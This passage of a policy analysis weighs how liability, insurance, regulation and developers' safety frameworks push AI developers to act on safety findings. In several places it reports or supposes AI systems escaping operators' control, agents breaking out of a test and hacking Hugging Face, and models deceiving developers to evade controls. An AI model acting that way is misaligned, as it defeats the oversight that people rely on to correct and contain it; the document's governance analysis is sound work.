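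Smaller companies reach this limit much sooner. Character.AI, which investors once valued at $1bn, went bankrupt in October 2026 (Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). It faced several lawsuits but had also struggled to earn revenue, so the bankruptcy doesn't show that liability ruined it. But anyone who wins a claim against a bankrupt company may collect only part of the money, unless the case has a richer defendant, such as Google.

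Human extinction would leave nobody to bring a claim and no court to hear it, so the threat of damages gives a developer no reason to prevent extinction.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this limit. Courts cannot collect after a catastrophe, but they could charge the developer for the risk earlier, when a similar failure does limited damage. Weil would let them award punitive damages in such cases even if the developer was not malicious or reckless. The award would reflect the larger, uninsurable disaster that the developer risked. He also wants courts to treat training and deploying advanced AI as an unusually dangerous activity, subject to strict liability.

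In the example, the developer's calculation leaves out $4bn of the expected harm. Suppose the flaw also has a 10 percent chance of causing a near miss, in which an AI system escapes its operators' control and does $10m of damage before they stop it. A $40bn award after a near miss would add $4bn (10 percent of $40bn) to the developer's expected costs, bringing them to the full $5bn. The developer would then buy the $2bn safeguard.

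The calculation works only if near misses are common enough. At 4 percent, the award would have to be $100bn, which is everything the developer has. If near misses were any rarer, the developer could not pay enough. Some disasters might also happen without a compensable near miss beforehand, for instance if an AI system behaved well until it was powerful enough to do great harm. Such large awards would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, or to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while leaving the underlying cause in place.

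Courts would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the chance of disaster in the example were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the right award would be $4bn instead of $40bn, and experts on AI risk disagree by more than a factor of ten. A defender of the proposal can answer that ignoring the risk treats it as zero, which is probably a worse estimate.

American constitutional law may be the more immediate obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's damages would be acceptable, and the award in the example is 4,000 times the damages. In 2007 the court added that juries may not punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case. The argument has some support from a 1993 case, in which the court allowed a ratio of more than 500 to 1, partly because the defendant's conduct could have done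 far more harm than it did. But Weil's awards would go well beyond that ratio.

### The 2026 dispute over liability shields

In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, urged Congress not to protect AI developers from lawsuits. He told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He repeated the position on television. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for its AI agents breaking out of a test and hacking the company Hugging Face.

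Bessent said the developers were asking for a liability exemption, which seems to overstate at least Anthropic's request. FedScoop notes that Dario Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" in his essay on slowing AI development. The waiver was probably meant to let competitors discuss safety without breaking competition law, rather than to stop victims from suing. Bessent's description fits OpenAI better, which had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms involving AI.

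Some proposals in Congress would make it easier to sue AI developers. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March would expose developers to negligence and strict liability claims and cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit their liability (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). In October a House Democrat circulated a draft to help victims sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

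A separate Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Victims in the United States mostly sue under state law, so a broadly worded override could, in effect, partly shield companies from liability.

Supporters of a shield argue that unpredictable lawsuits would keep useful products off the market, especially when the harm comes from a user's crime. Lawmakers could shield only developers that meet a safety standard, which would reward developers for acting on findings. An unconditional shield would weaken their incentive to act. With a 30 percent chance of exposure, the invented developer fixed its flaw because it risked losing $2bn. If $1bn of that loss were damages and a shield removed them, B + pL would fall from $700m to $400m. The fix would still cost $600m, so the developer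 would release the model without it.

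## Insurance

A developer that ignores a safety finding may not be sued until years later. Liability insurance can make the developer pay part of the cost of a lawsuit sooner. The developer pays a yearly premium, and in return the insurer covers damages the developer may owe, up to a limit. Because the insurer loses money when the developer causes harm, it has a reason to ask about safety findings before anyone is hurt.

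### How an insurer puts a price on a finding

An insurer first examines the company that wants cover. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely a system is to make errors, which amounts to an audit. After a bad result, the insurer can refuse cover, charge more or demand a safeguard first. It can also keep checking after the policy begins. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, suggests that a large new training run or a decision to let anyone download a model should trigger a new assessment.

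After an accident, the insurer can refuse to pay if the developer broke the policy's terms, for instance by switching off a required safeguard. This threat works on a developer that could pay the damages itself but would be very reluctant to. It has little effect on a developer that would go bankrupt anyway, and if the insurer does refuse, the victims lose the insurance money too.

Executives often have separate insurance for claims against them personally. The investor David Sacks, who sits on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny this cover because of a safety issue that staff reported internally. Executives would then have their own money at stake, but they would also have a reason to discourage such reports.

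In a hypothetical example, a developer wants $500m of cover for a year against harm that its AI agents do to outsiders. The insurer estimates a 1 percent chance of a claim for the full amount, so it expects to pay $5m on average. It charges $10m, which leaves room for expenses, profit and error. Insurers typically aim to pay out 40 to 60 percent of premiums in claims (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). After the agents break out of a test environment, the insurer raises its estimate to 4 percent and the premium to $40m. A $10m repair would reduce the chance to 1.5 percent and the premium to $15m.

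Whether the developer makes the repair depends on its insurance and its wealth:

| Developer | What the $10m repair saves it in a year | Does it make the repair? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, able to pay $500m | $12.5m | Yes |
| Uninsured, with only $100m to lose | $2.5m | No |
| Insured, at a premium that ignores the test | Nothing | No |
| Insured, at a premium that follows the test | $25m | Yes |

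### Whether insured companies take less care

A company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard, and it is the main objection to relying on insurers for safety. In the example, a wealthy developer makes the repair when it has no insurance and skips it once it buys a policy at a fixed price. Insurers usually make the customer pay the first part of any loss, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

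Cristian Trout replies that AI developers already bear too little of the risk. They are racing for market share, their rivals benefit from any safety research they pay for, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt them. An insurer could therefore improve the situation even if it didn't eliminate moral hazard. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that helps insurers cover AI, but he did this research before joining and without its funding.

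Evidence from other kinds of insurance is mixed. Among the studies Trout collects, one found strong evidence that car insurance made drivers less careful. Another found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 percent safer, although they had volunteered and were already safer than average. Insurance seems to have made some companies less careful about small, frequent pollution but more careful about catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from waste storage tanks. This pattern fits Trout's argument, since a company already pays for most small accidents but can escape much of the cost of a huge one.

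The closest precedent for insuring AI is cyber insurance, where the technology also changes quickly and one fault can hit many companies at once. It has been profitable for insurers, who paid out only 32.4 percent of their cyber premiums in 2017, even though the NotPetya cyberattack cost them about $3bn that year. Payouts jumped in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, and later returned to normal.

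Insurers can profit without making anyone safer. They can estimate total losses well while hardly distinguishing careful customers from careless ones, and cyber policies exclude or limit many of the worst losses. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two prominent sceptics, expect AI premiums to depend heavily on easily checked facts such as a company's size and industry. A failed safety test would then barely change the premium. Trout answers that even a crude premium rises as a developer expands, so it discourages releasing too much too soon. That may be true, but such a premium gives the developer no reason to fix a particular flaw.

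Cyber insurers have done better by setting conditions for cover and observing customers' systems directly. They used to rely on long yearly questionnaires that customers filled in. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that they now scan customers' systems continuously and largely agree on requiring certain protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. An AI insurer could likewise attack a live model to see how it responds. Such tests are fairly cheap, while a nuclear insurer can't test a reactor by causing a meltdown.

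Insurers have also suppressed findings. After some cyberattacks, they have provided lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their conclusions with the attacked company, because a written account of its mistakes could help victims prove negligence. The company may pay less in damages, but it learns less about how to prevent the next attack. Trout thinks only the law can fix this, either by requiring companies to disclose incidents or by making them strictly liable.

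### The market in late 2026

Most insured AI risk is covered by ordinary policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude it. The broker Aon puts this "silent" share at more than 90 percent, according to Hindustan Times. An insurer that hasn't considered a risk can't charge for it or attach conditions to it, so silent cover creates moral hazard and does nothing to offset it.

Insurers are starting to withdraw this cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for most American commercial insurers, published forms that let an insurer exclude generative AI from general liability policies, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states by the middle of the year. Not all are in use, and AIG told a state regulator it had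 no immediate plans to apply its exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose them.

Exclusions could put pressure on developers through their customers. A bank that can't insure itself against a chatbot's mistakes has to bear the losses, make the developer promise to bear them, or buy separate AI cover. In January 2027, Cowbell will join the insurers that sell such cover, with a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses whose AI agents exceed their authority or leak data (National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*).

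*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, argues that smaller AI companies buy insurance to win business customers, and must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, which writes technical standards and carries out audits for this kind of insurance, with backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market. They therefore have an interest in making this argument, but the mechanism is plausible. The insurance covers the failures that customers worry about.

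The cover available to frontier developers is tiny for companies of their size. Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50m. The hypothetical developer with the fraud flaw would fix it only if the expected loss exceeded $500m, and nobody would pay that much for a policy that pays out at most $50m. If a failed test raised the price from 2 to 8 percent of the limit, as in the example above, the developer would need about $8.3bn of cover for the increase to reach $500m. The head of Testudo, another AI insurer, says the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist.

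Past claims are too small to explain the shortage. The AI cases that the insurer Allianz describes could cost the whole industry around $100m, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), which is little for an industry of that size. Insurers are more afraid of many claims arriving together. Aon's Kevin Kalinich thinks they could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m from a single company. But a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, and an insurer relies on most of its customers having no claim in a given year. Similarly, Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* reports that the economist Martin Eling considers operational errors with clear causes and limited losses insurable, and failures that hit many organisations at once much less so.

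Anthropic warns in its prospectus that insuring a catastrophe may be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate" (quoted in National Law Review). Insurers and brokers agree, so this is more than the usual caution of a prospectus. Smaller losses can also exceed a developer's cover. Anthropic's insurance did not pay all of its $1.5bn copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

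### A mutual insurer for frontier developers

If ordinary insurers won't sell enough cover, developers could insure one another through a mutual. A mutual is an insurer that is owned by its policyholders, who pay its claims through their premiums and get back any surplus. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Trout and AIUC's founders, proposes a mutual for frontier developers that would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool money for safety research.

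American nuclear power is the model. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 hurt every company that owned a reactor, including those that ran theirs well. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which has experts from each company inspect the others' plants.

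INPO rates each nuclear plant and relies mostly on peer pressure, but its inspections also affect what plants pay for insurance. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), insures only INPO members and uses the inspections to set premiums. NEIL mainly covers damage to the owners' own plants and the cost of shutdowns. For harm to outsiders, owners buy cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies that also sends engineers to inspect plants and adds a surcharge for problems they find. The second arrangement is closer to what AI would need, since it prices harm to people who have no share in the company.

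Nuclear insurance premiums seem to have reflected the danger fairly well. A 1981 study used them to infer that insurers expected one serious accident in about 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was one in 20,000 years. Later accident data supported the insurers' estimate, which is encouraging for anyone who has to price AI risk with few past accidents to go on.

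The effect of insurance on safety is harder to determine. Critical incidents at American plants have since fallen more than tenfold, but federal regulators were also pressing for improvements during that period. American Nuclear Insurers had covered plants for two decades before the Three Mile Island accident and did not prevent it. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals work better than ordinary insurers.

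Members of a mutual insurer monitor each other because they pay for each other's mistakes. Suppose five developers share one equally, and one of them causes $10bn of insured harm. Each pays $2bn. The careless developer pays only a fifth of the total, which is moral hazard again, but the other four lose $8bn between them through no fault of their own. Members therefore have good reason to inspect each other beforehand and to charge a member more if they dislike what they find. Their engineers would also know what to look for.

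The interest that members of a mutual insurer share can just as easily lead them to hide a finding. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. A mutual could also keep safety standards low. In a negligence case, courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry, so if every developer skips an expensive test, none of them looks careless. Strict liability would remove most of the temptation to skip it. Members might also try to shut out a new competitor, although that would probably be an illegal boycott under American competition law.

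Frontier developers may find cooperation harder than the nuclear companies did. Those companies mostly sold electricity in separate regions, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and would be showing their secrets to rivals. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), written by a member of INPO's advisory board, doubts that AI developers would lend out their best engineers. It also argues that industries police themselves partly because they fear the government will otherwise step in, and that this threat has become weak in the United States. INPO once got two top executives at a plant owner fired by passing damaging information to the federal regulator, which could revoke licences. An AI mutual would need a regulator with comparable power to report to.

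### Voluntary cover, mandatory cover and government backstops

When insurance is voluntary, the developers that most need an insurer's inspections are the least likely to buy cover. A company that would go bankrupt in a disaster gains little by insuring losses it would never have paid, and overconfident founders will think any premium too high. Voluntary cover therefore mainly strengthens the incentive to prevent product failures, where customers ask developers to be insured.

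Weil wants the law to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, and the insurers would assess the models. He prefers insurers to certifiers paid by developers, because an insurer that approves a dangerous model has to pay for the harm. Insurers would also charge more for a model that is hard to evaluate, so developers could save money by sharing their findings.

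Trout warns that a weak insurance requirement would change little. If developers could meet it with a $100m policy that excluded catastrophes, insurers would have no reason to study the worst risks. The largest companies could also buy the policy from an insurer they owned, which would do little to restrain them. He would require at least $2bn of cover for specified catastrophes, from a financially strong outside insurer. His conversations with insurers suggest they would charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and he expects the market to fail well before cover reaches $2bn. The government would therefore have to encourage a mutual insurer or, failing that, force insurers to form a pool.

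Even a $2bn policy would barely affect a large developer's finances. For the developer in the earlier example, with $100bn of assets and a 1 percent chance of causing $500bn of harm, it would raise the expected payment of $1bn by about $20m, plus the insurer's margin. The same policy would affect a developer with $100m of assets far more. For large developers, most of the benefit would have to come from the inspections and conditions attached to the policy.

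Weil concedes that premiums won't reflect the most extreme disasters, because such disasters would bankrupt the insurer too. But he argues that the precautions against smaller accidents and extreme disasters overlap, since better containment prevents both a costly break-in like the one at Hugging Face and something much worse. This seems right for escapes from a test environment, but not for disasters that come without a smaller accident first.

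Under a government backstop, the state pays for losses above what private insurers cover. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes federal cover for extreme losses, on top of mandatory private insurance and an industry pool. A backstop can persuade insurers to enter a market they would otherwise avoid, and those insurers inspect the companies they cover. By itself, though, a backstop weakens the incentive to take care, because taxpayers bear the worst losses. Trout replies that the government would probably rescue victims or the industry anyway, so it may as well agree to do so in advance and ask for safeguards and a fee in return. The fee would have to vary with risk to reward care. America's oil-spill fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax per barrel, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one.

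Developers could also provide the backstop themselves. Since 1975, every American reactor operator has had to pay a share of any nuclear accident costs that exceed the private cover. Weil suggests the same for frontier developers, which would give each of them a stake in its rivals' safety. But Trout points out that nuclear operators had been liable for these payments for years before Three Mile Island and did not set up a mutual insurer or an effective system for policing each other until after the accident. Companies apparently find it easy to ignore a payment that comes due only after a disaster, which is an argument for collecting premiums beforehand.

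## Regulators: fines, reporting duties and market access

Before a model has hurt anyone, regulators can order its developer to report a safety finding, fine the developer for hiding one, or keep the model off the market if it is dangerous. Whether these powers change the developer's decision depends on what the law requires and on the penalties for breaking it.

### The expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker set out the usual theory of deterrence in 1968. Someone tempted to break a rule compares the gain with the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught times the sanction (pL in the inequality).

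Becker's theory suggests inspecting rarely and punishing heavily, because inspections cost a government money and raising a fine costs it almost nothing. A 1 percent chance of a $500m fine has the same expected value as a 10 percent chance of a $50m fine. In practice, governments can't take this very far, because a company can't pay more than it owns, courts object to disproportionate punishments, and managers may treat a 1 percent chance as zero.

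Detection is especially hard with AI because the developer is often the only one who has the finding. If the invented developer worried only about a fine and saw a 30 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to be about $1.7bn to bring its expected loss to $500m, the level at which it fixes the fraud flaw.

A law can require a developer to report a finding or to act on it. Under a pure reporting law, a developer can disclose a dangerous flaw, ship the model anyway and still comply. The report then matters only if it alerts someone else who can penalise the developer, such as a customer or a court. Under a duty to act, ignoring the finding is itself an offence.

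### What the EU, California and New York require

| Law | What the developer must report | When it must act on a finding | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (most capable general-purpose models) | Serious incidents, and whatever information the European Commission requests | When it finds a systemic risk, or when the Commission requests a measure | 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
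| California's SB 53 | Risk assessments with each new model; critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | When its own safety framework requires it | $1m per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | The same, but critical incidents within 72 hours | When its own safety framework requires it | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |

The EU comes closest to imposing a general duty to act. The AI Act's strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. If the European Commission's own evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk,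 it can request safeguards under Article 93. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The AI Act calls these "requests", but the official text in the European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for ignoring them, whether deliberately or through negligence. It allows the same fines for giving the Commission misleading information or refusing it access to a model. On paper, hiding a finding from the regulator is therefore as risky for a developer as ignoring one.

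California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the developer (full text in the AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500m must publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A bad test result obliges them to act only if their framework requires it, so a company can limit what it must do by promising little. It can also weaken an existing promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

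Few incidents are serious enough to require a report under California's SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, from a single incident. A developer has to report the theft of a model only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe of that size. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so the rule on deception is probably the only one that could cover them.

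Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. This confidentiality protects trade secrets and keeps attackers from learning about weaknesses, but customers, investors and insurers can't react to incidents they don't hear about.

SB 53 improves the odds of detection by protecting some employees. A developer may not punish staff who work on these risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general. Legislators removed the protection for contractors before the bill passed, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

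New York copied most of California's definitions. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72-hour reporting period starts once the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened, so it can't postpone the deadline by prolonging its investigation. A new office in the state's financial regulator can also add reporting requirements. Large developers must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in New York, but the statement lists owners, addresses and contacts rather than safety results. The fine for not filing it is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

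Earlier versions of both the New York and California laws were stronger. The version of the RAISE Act in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) prohibited releases that posed a risk of critical harm. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment also cut the maximum fines from $10m and $30m to $1m and $3m respectively. California's legislature cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10m to $1m and limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

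An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have tied the maximum penalty to the cost of the computing used to train the model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the maximums as 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that took $1bn of computing to train, that would be $100m and $300m.

### The fines in minutes of revenue

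American fines are small relative to a leading developer's revenue. Anthropic's prospectus reports revenue of $16,286m for the first half of 2026, or about $90m a day, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). California's maximum fine of $1m equals about 16 minutes of that revenue, and New York's maximum of $3m equals about 48 minutes. New York's daily fine for not filing a disclosure statement equals about one second. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) gives a reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8bn, and at that rate $1m equals about eight minutes.

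The EU's maximum fine is larger and rises with the company's turnover in the previous year, so it lags behind when a company grows as fast as Anthropic. Three percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4,585m is about $138m, or a day and a half of revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026. If its fourth-quarter revenue matches that of the third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50bn, and a fine imposed in 2027 could reach $1.5bn. The prospect of that fine would make the invented developer fix its flaw if it thought the chance of the full fine was above one in three.

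A low maximum fine also weakens the duty to report. If reporting an incident would make customers cancel $20m of orders, a developer that weighed only those orders against the $1m maximum fine would save $19m by keeping quiet, even if California were certain to catch it. Real developers have other reasons to report, since concealment can lead to lawsuits and bad publicity, and many managers obey the law because it is the law. SB 53 probably influences developers much more by making concealment illegal than by threatening a fine.

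### Enforcement so far

The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, though a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a dangerous one (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 11*). Before fining a developer of these models, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission could not impose these fines until August 2026, so the law's short record gives little indication of how strictly it will apply the rules.

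The Midas Project, a watchdog group, filed the best-known complaint under SB 53 in February 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. California's attorney general would not tell Fortune whether he was investigating. The dispute shows a weakness of holding a company to a framework it wrote itself, because the company can also claim to know best what it meant.

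An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5bn, about 9 percent of its previous year's revenue, for breaking a privacy order. If the investigation leads to safety orders, a developer that broke one could face a far larger fine than SB 53 allows.

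The most expensive intervention may have been American export controls, which involved no fine. They led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models on June 12, 2026. It restored access on July 1, the day after the government lifted the restrictions (The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). The lost sales are unknown, since customers could still use Anthropic's other models. If a government stopped all of the company's sales, it would lose about $90m a day in sales at the first-half rate, equal to 90 maximum fines in California.

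### Grok's sexualised images

A clearer test of threats to block a service came in January 2026. Users of the social network X had discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner, xAI, would edit photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or wearing even less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

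Regulators reacted within days. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, demanded an explanation from X on January 5, and on January 8 the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok. On January 9, X let only paying subscribers generate images in replies. Subscribers could still make the images, and the British government called the restriction insulting to the victims.

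Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia the next day. On January 12 Ofcom opened a formal investigation under a law that lets it fine a company up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue and ask a court to block a service. British ministers said they would support a block. On January 14 California's attorney general opened his own investigation, and X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people on the network to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers.

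X went from a partial restriction to a much broader one within five days, and the first national blocks came between the two. This timing doesn't prove that the blocks caused the change, because X also faced possible fines, public anger and a request from American senators that Apple and Google remove its app from their stores. The link between blocks and safeguards is clearest in Malaysia and Indonesia, which restored access only after X had promised or introduced safeguards.

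Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the announcement found that it still produced sexualised images of people in most of their attempts, even when they told it that the person had not consented. A regulator that lifts a block because of a company's promise also needs to test whether the company has kept it.

Grok was a fairly easy case for regulators, because anyone on X could see the images and xAI could restrict one feature without withdrawing the whole model. Regulators would find it harder to use the same threat over a hidden flaw in a model that banks and hospitals depend on, because they would first have to learn about the flaw, and a block would also hurt those customers.

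### Blocking powers in Congress

By mid-October 2026 Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would override some state laws. The draft mostly follows the state laws on frameworks and incident reports, but with fines of up to $1m a day, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A violation that lasted 100 days could cost a developer up to $100m, slightly more than one day of Anthropic's revenue.

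A safety finding helped produce this draft. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model motivated her to support the draft.

Other bills would give the government control over releases. The two representatives' FRONTIER Act would let it halt the deployment of dangerous models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The regulator would then produce some of the findings itself, so a developer could no longer avoid a bad result by skipping the test.

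Anthropic has written a bill too, as Politico's Owen Dahlkamp first reported on October 16. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1bn in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington. The bill would also override certain state laws.

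Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the blocking power would not cover a model likely to kill only a few people or one that enabled fraud. It would therefore not cover the invented developer's flaw, even though victims stood to lose $1.5bn. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has done that much harm so far.

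The word "imminent" may matter more than the $1bn. Because the bill concerns risk, the government could act before any damage occurred, but it would have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was close. A test showing that a model can help make a biological weapon doesn't show that anyone is about to make one. Anthropic's public proposal from June sounded broader. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company asked for governments to be able to block models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and for fines tied to global revenue.

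Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the reported bill "pretty reasonable". He said it was more than other frontier developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has a direct interest in requiring a judge's order because the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June. The requirement could also protect the public from a government that used safety as an excuse to punish a company it disliked.

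### The case against heavier sanctions

If a developer can't tell exactly what a rule requires, the threat of a heavy sanction, such as a $1.5bn fine, may lead it to delay a harmless model or leave a market altogether. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* mentions complaints that the AI Act delays new models for Europe's 450 million citizens. Defenders of the law can answer that a delay is worthwhile if the developer uses it to fix something dangerous. They can also point out that the strictest American rules apply only to companies with more than $500m in revenue, many of which already published safety frameworks voluntarily.

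A severe penalty for bad test results can also discourage testing, as negligence law does. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring the tests and punishing developers who hide or ignore the results. A developer that promptly reports and fixes a flaw would then have little to fear from testing.

Critics of the large developers worry about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let these companies form a "safety cartel". Rules that are expensive to follow can keep out smaller rivals, and the leading American companies are asking for regulation while cheaper Chinese models threaten their business. Von Thun accepts that many of the American companies' concerns are sincere, and he wants public authorities to decide what counts as safe.

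Capture can also make rules too weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for a federal law explained how to override state laws in much more detail than how to measure danger or who would assess it. If Congress passed such a law before settling those questions, developers would immediately be free of the state rules, while their federal duties would still be largely undefined. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to be suspicious of rules that companies helped to write, but not of large fines themselves.

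Rules about a fast-moving technology also become outdated. California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but better methods may let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a threshold ten times lower and suggests that the law may eventually need to take account of a model's capabilities. California requires a state agency to review its definitions every year from 2027, but the agency can only recommend changes. A developer whose model falls below the existing threshold stays outside the law until the legislature changes it.

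## Developers' own commitments and the pressure of competition

California and New York require large developers to follow safety frameworks, which commit them in advance to how they will respond to a safety finding. A framework specifies a capability threshold, such as being able to help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It sets out how to test whether a model has reached that threshold and which safeguards the developer must have in place if it has.

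Writing the framework's rule early helps, when the company has no release date to meet. But once a test shows that a model has crossed the threshold, the framework affects the developer's decision only if breaking the rule would have negative consequences for the developer.

### What holds a developer to its promise

When a company publishes its safety commitments, employees, customers and journalists can compare its conduct with them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the October 2024 update, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter one led to rushed work. The delay was harmless and the reason for the longer interval is plausible, but a company's rules can constrain it only to a limited extent if it can rewrite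 them.

The framework that California's SB 53 makes binding may differ from a company's better-known policy. Anthropic deals with the law in a separate compliance document, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that the company has one version for the law and another that it means seriously. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. If a company broke a promise that appears only in its better-known policy, California might have no case under SB 53, but the FTC or investors could still argue that the promise was misleading.

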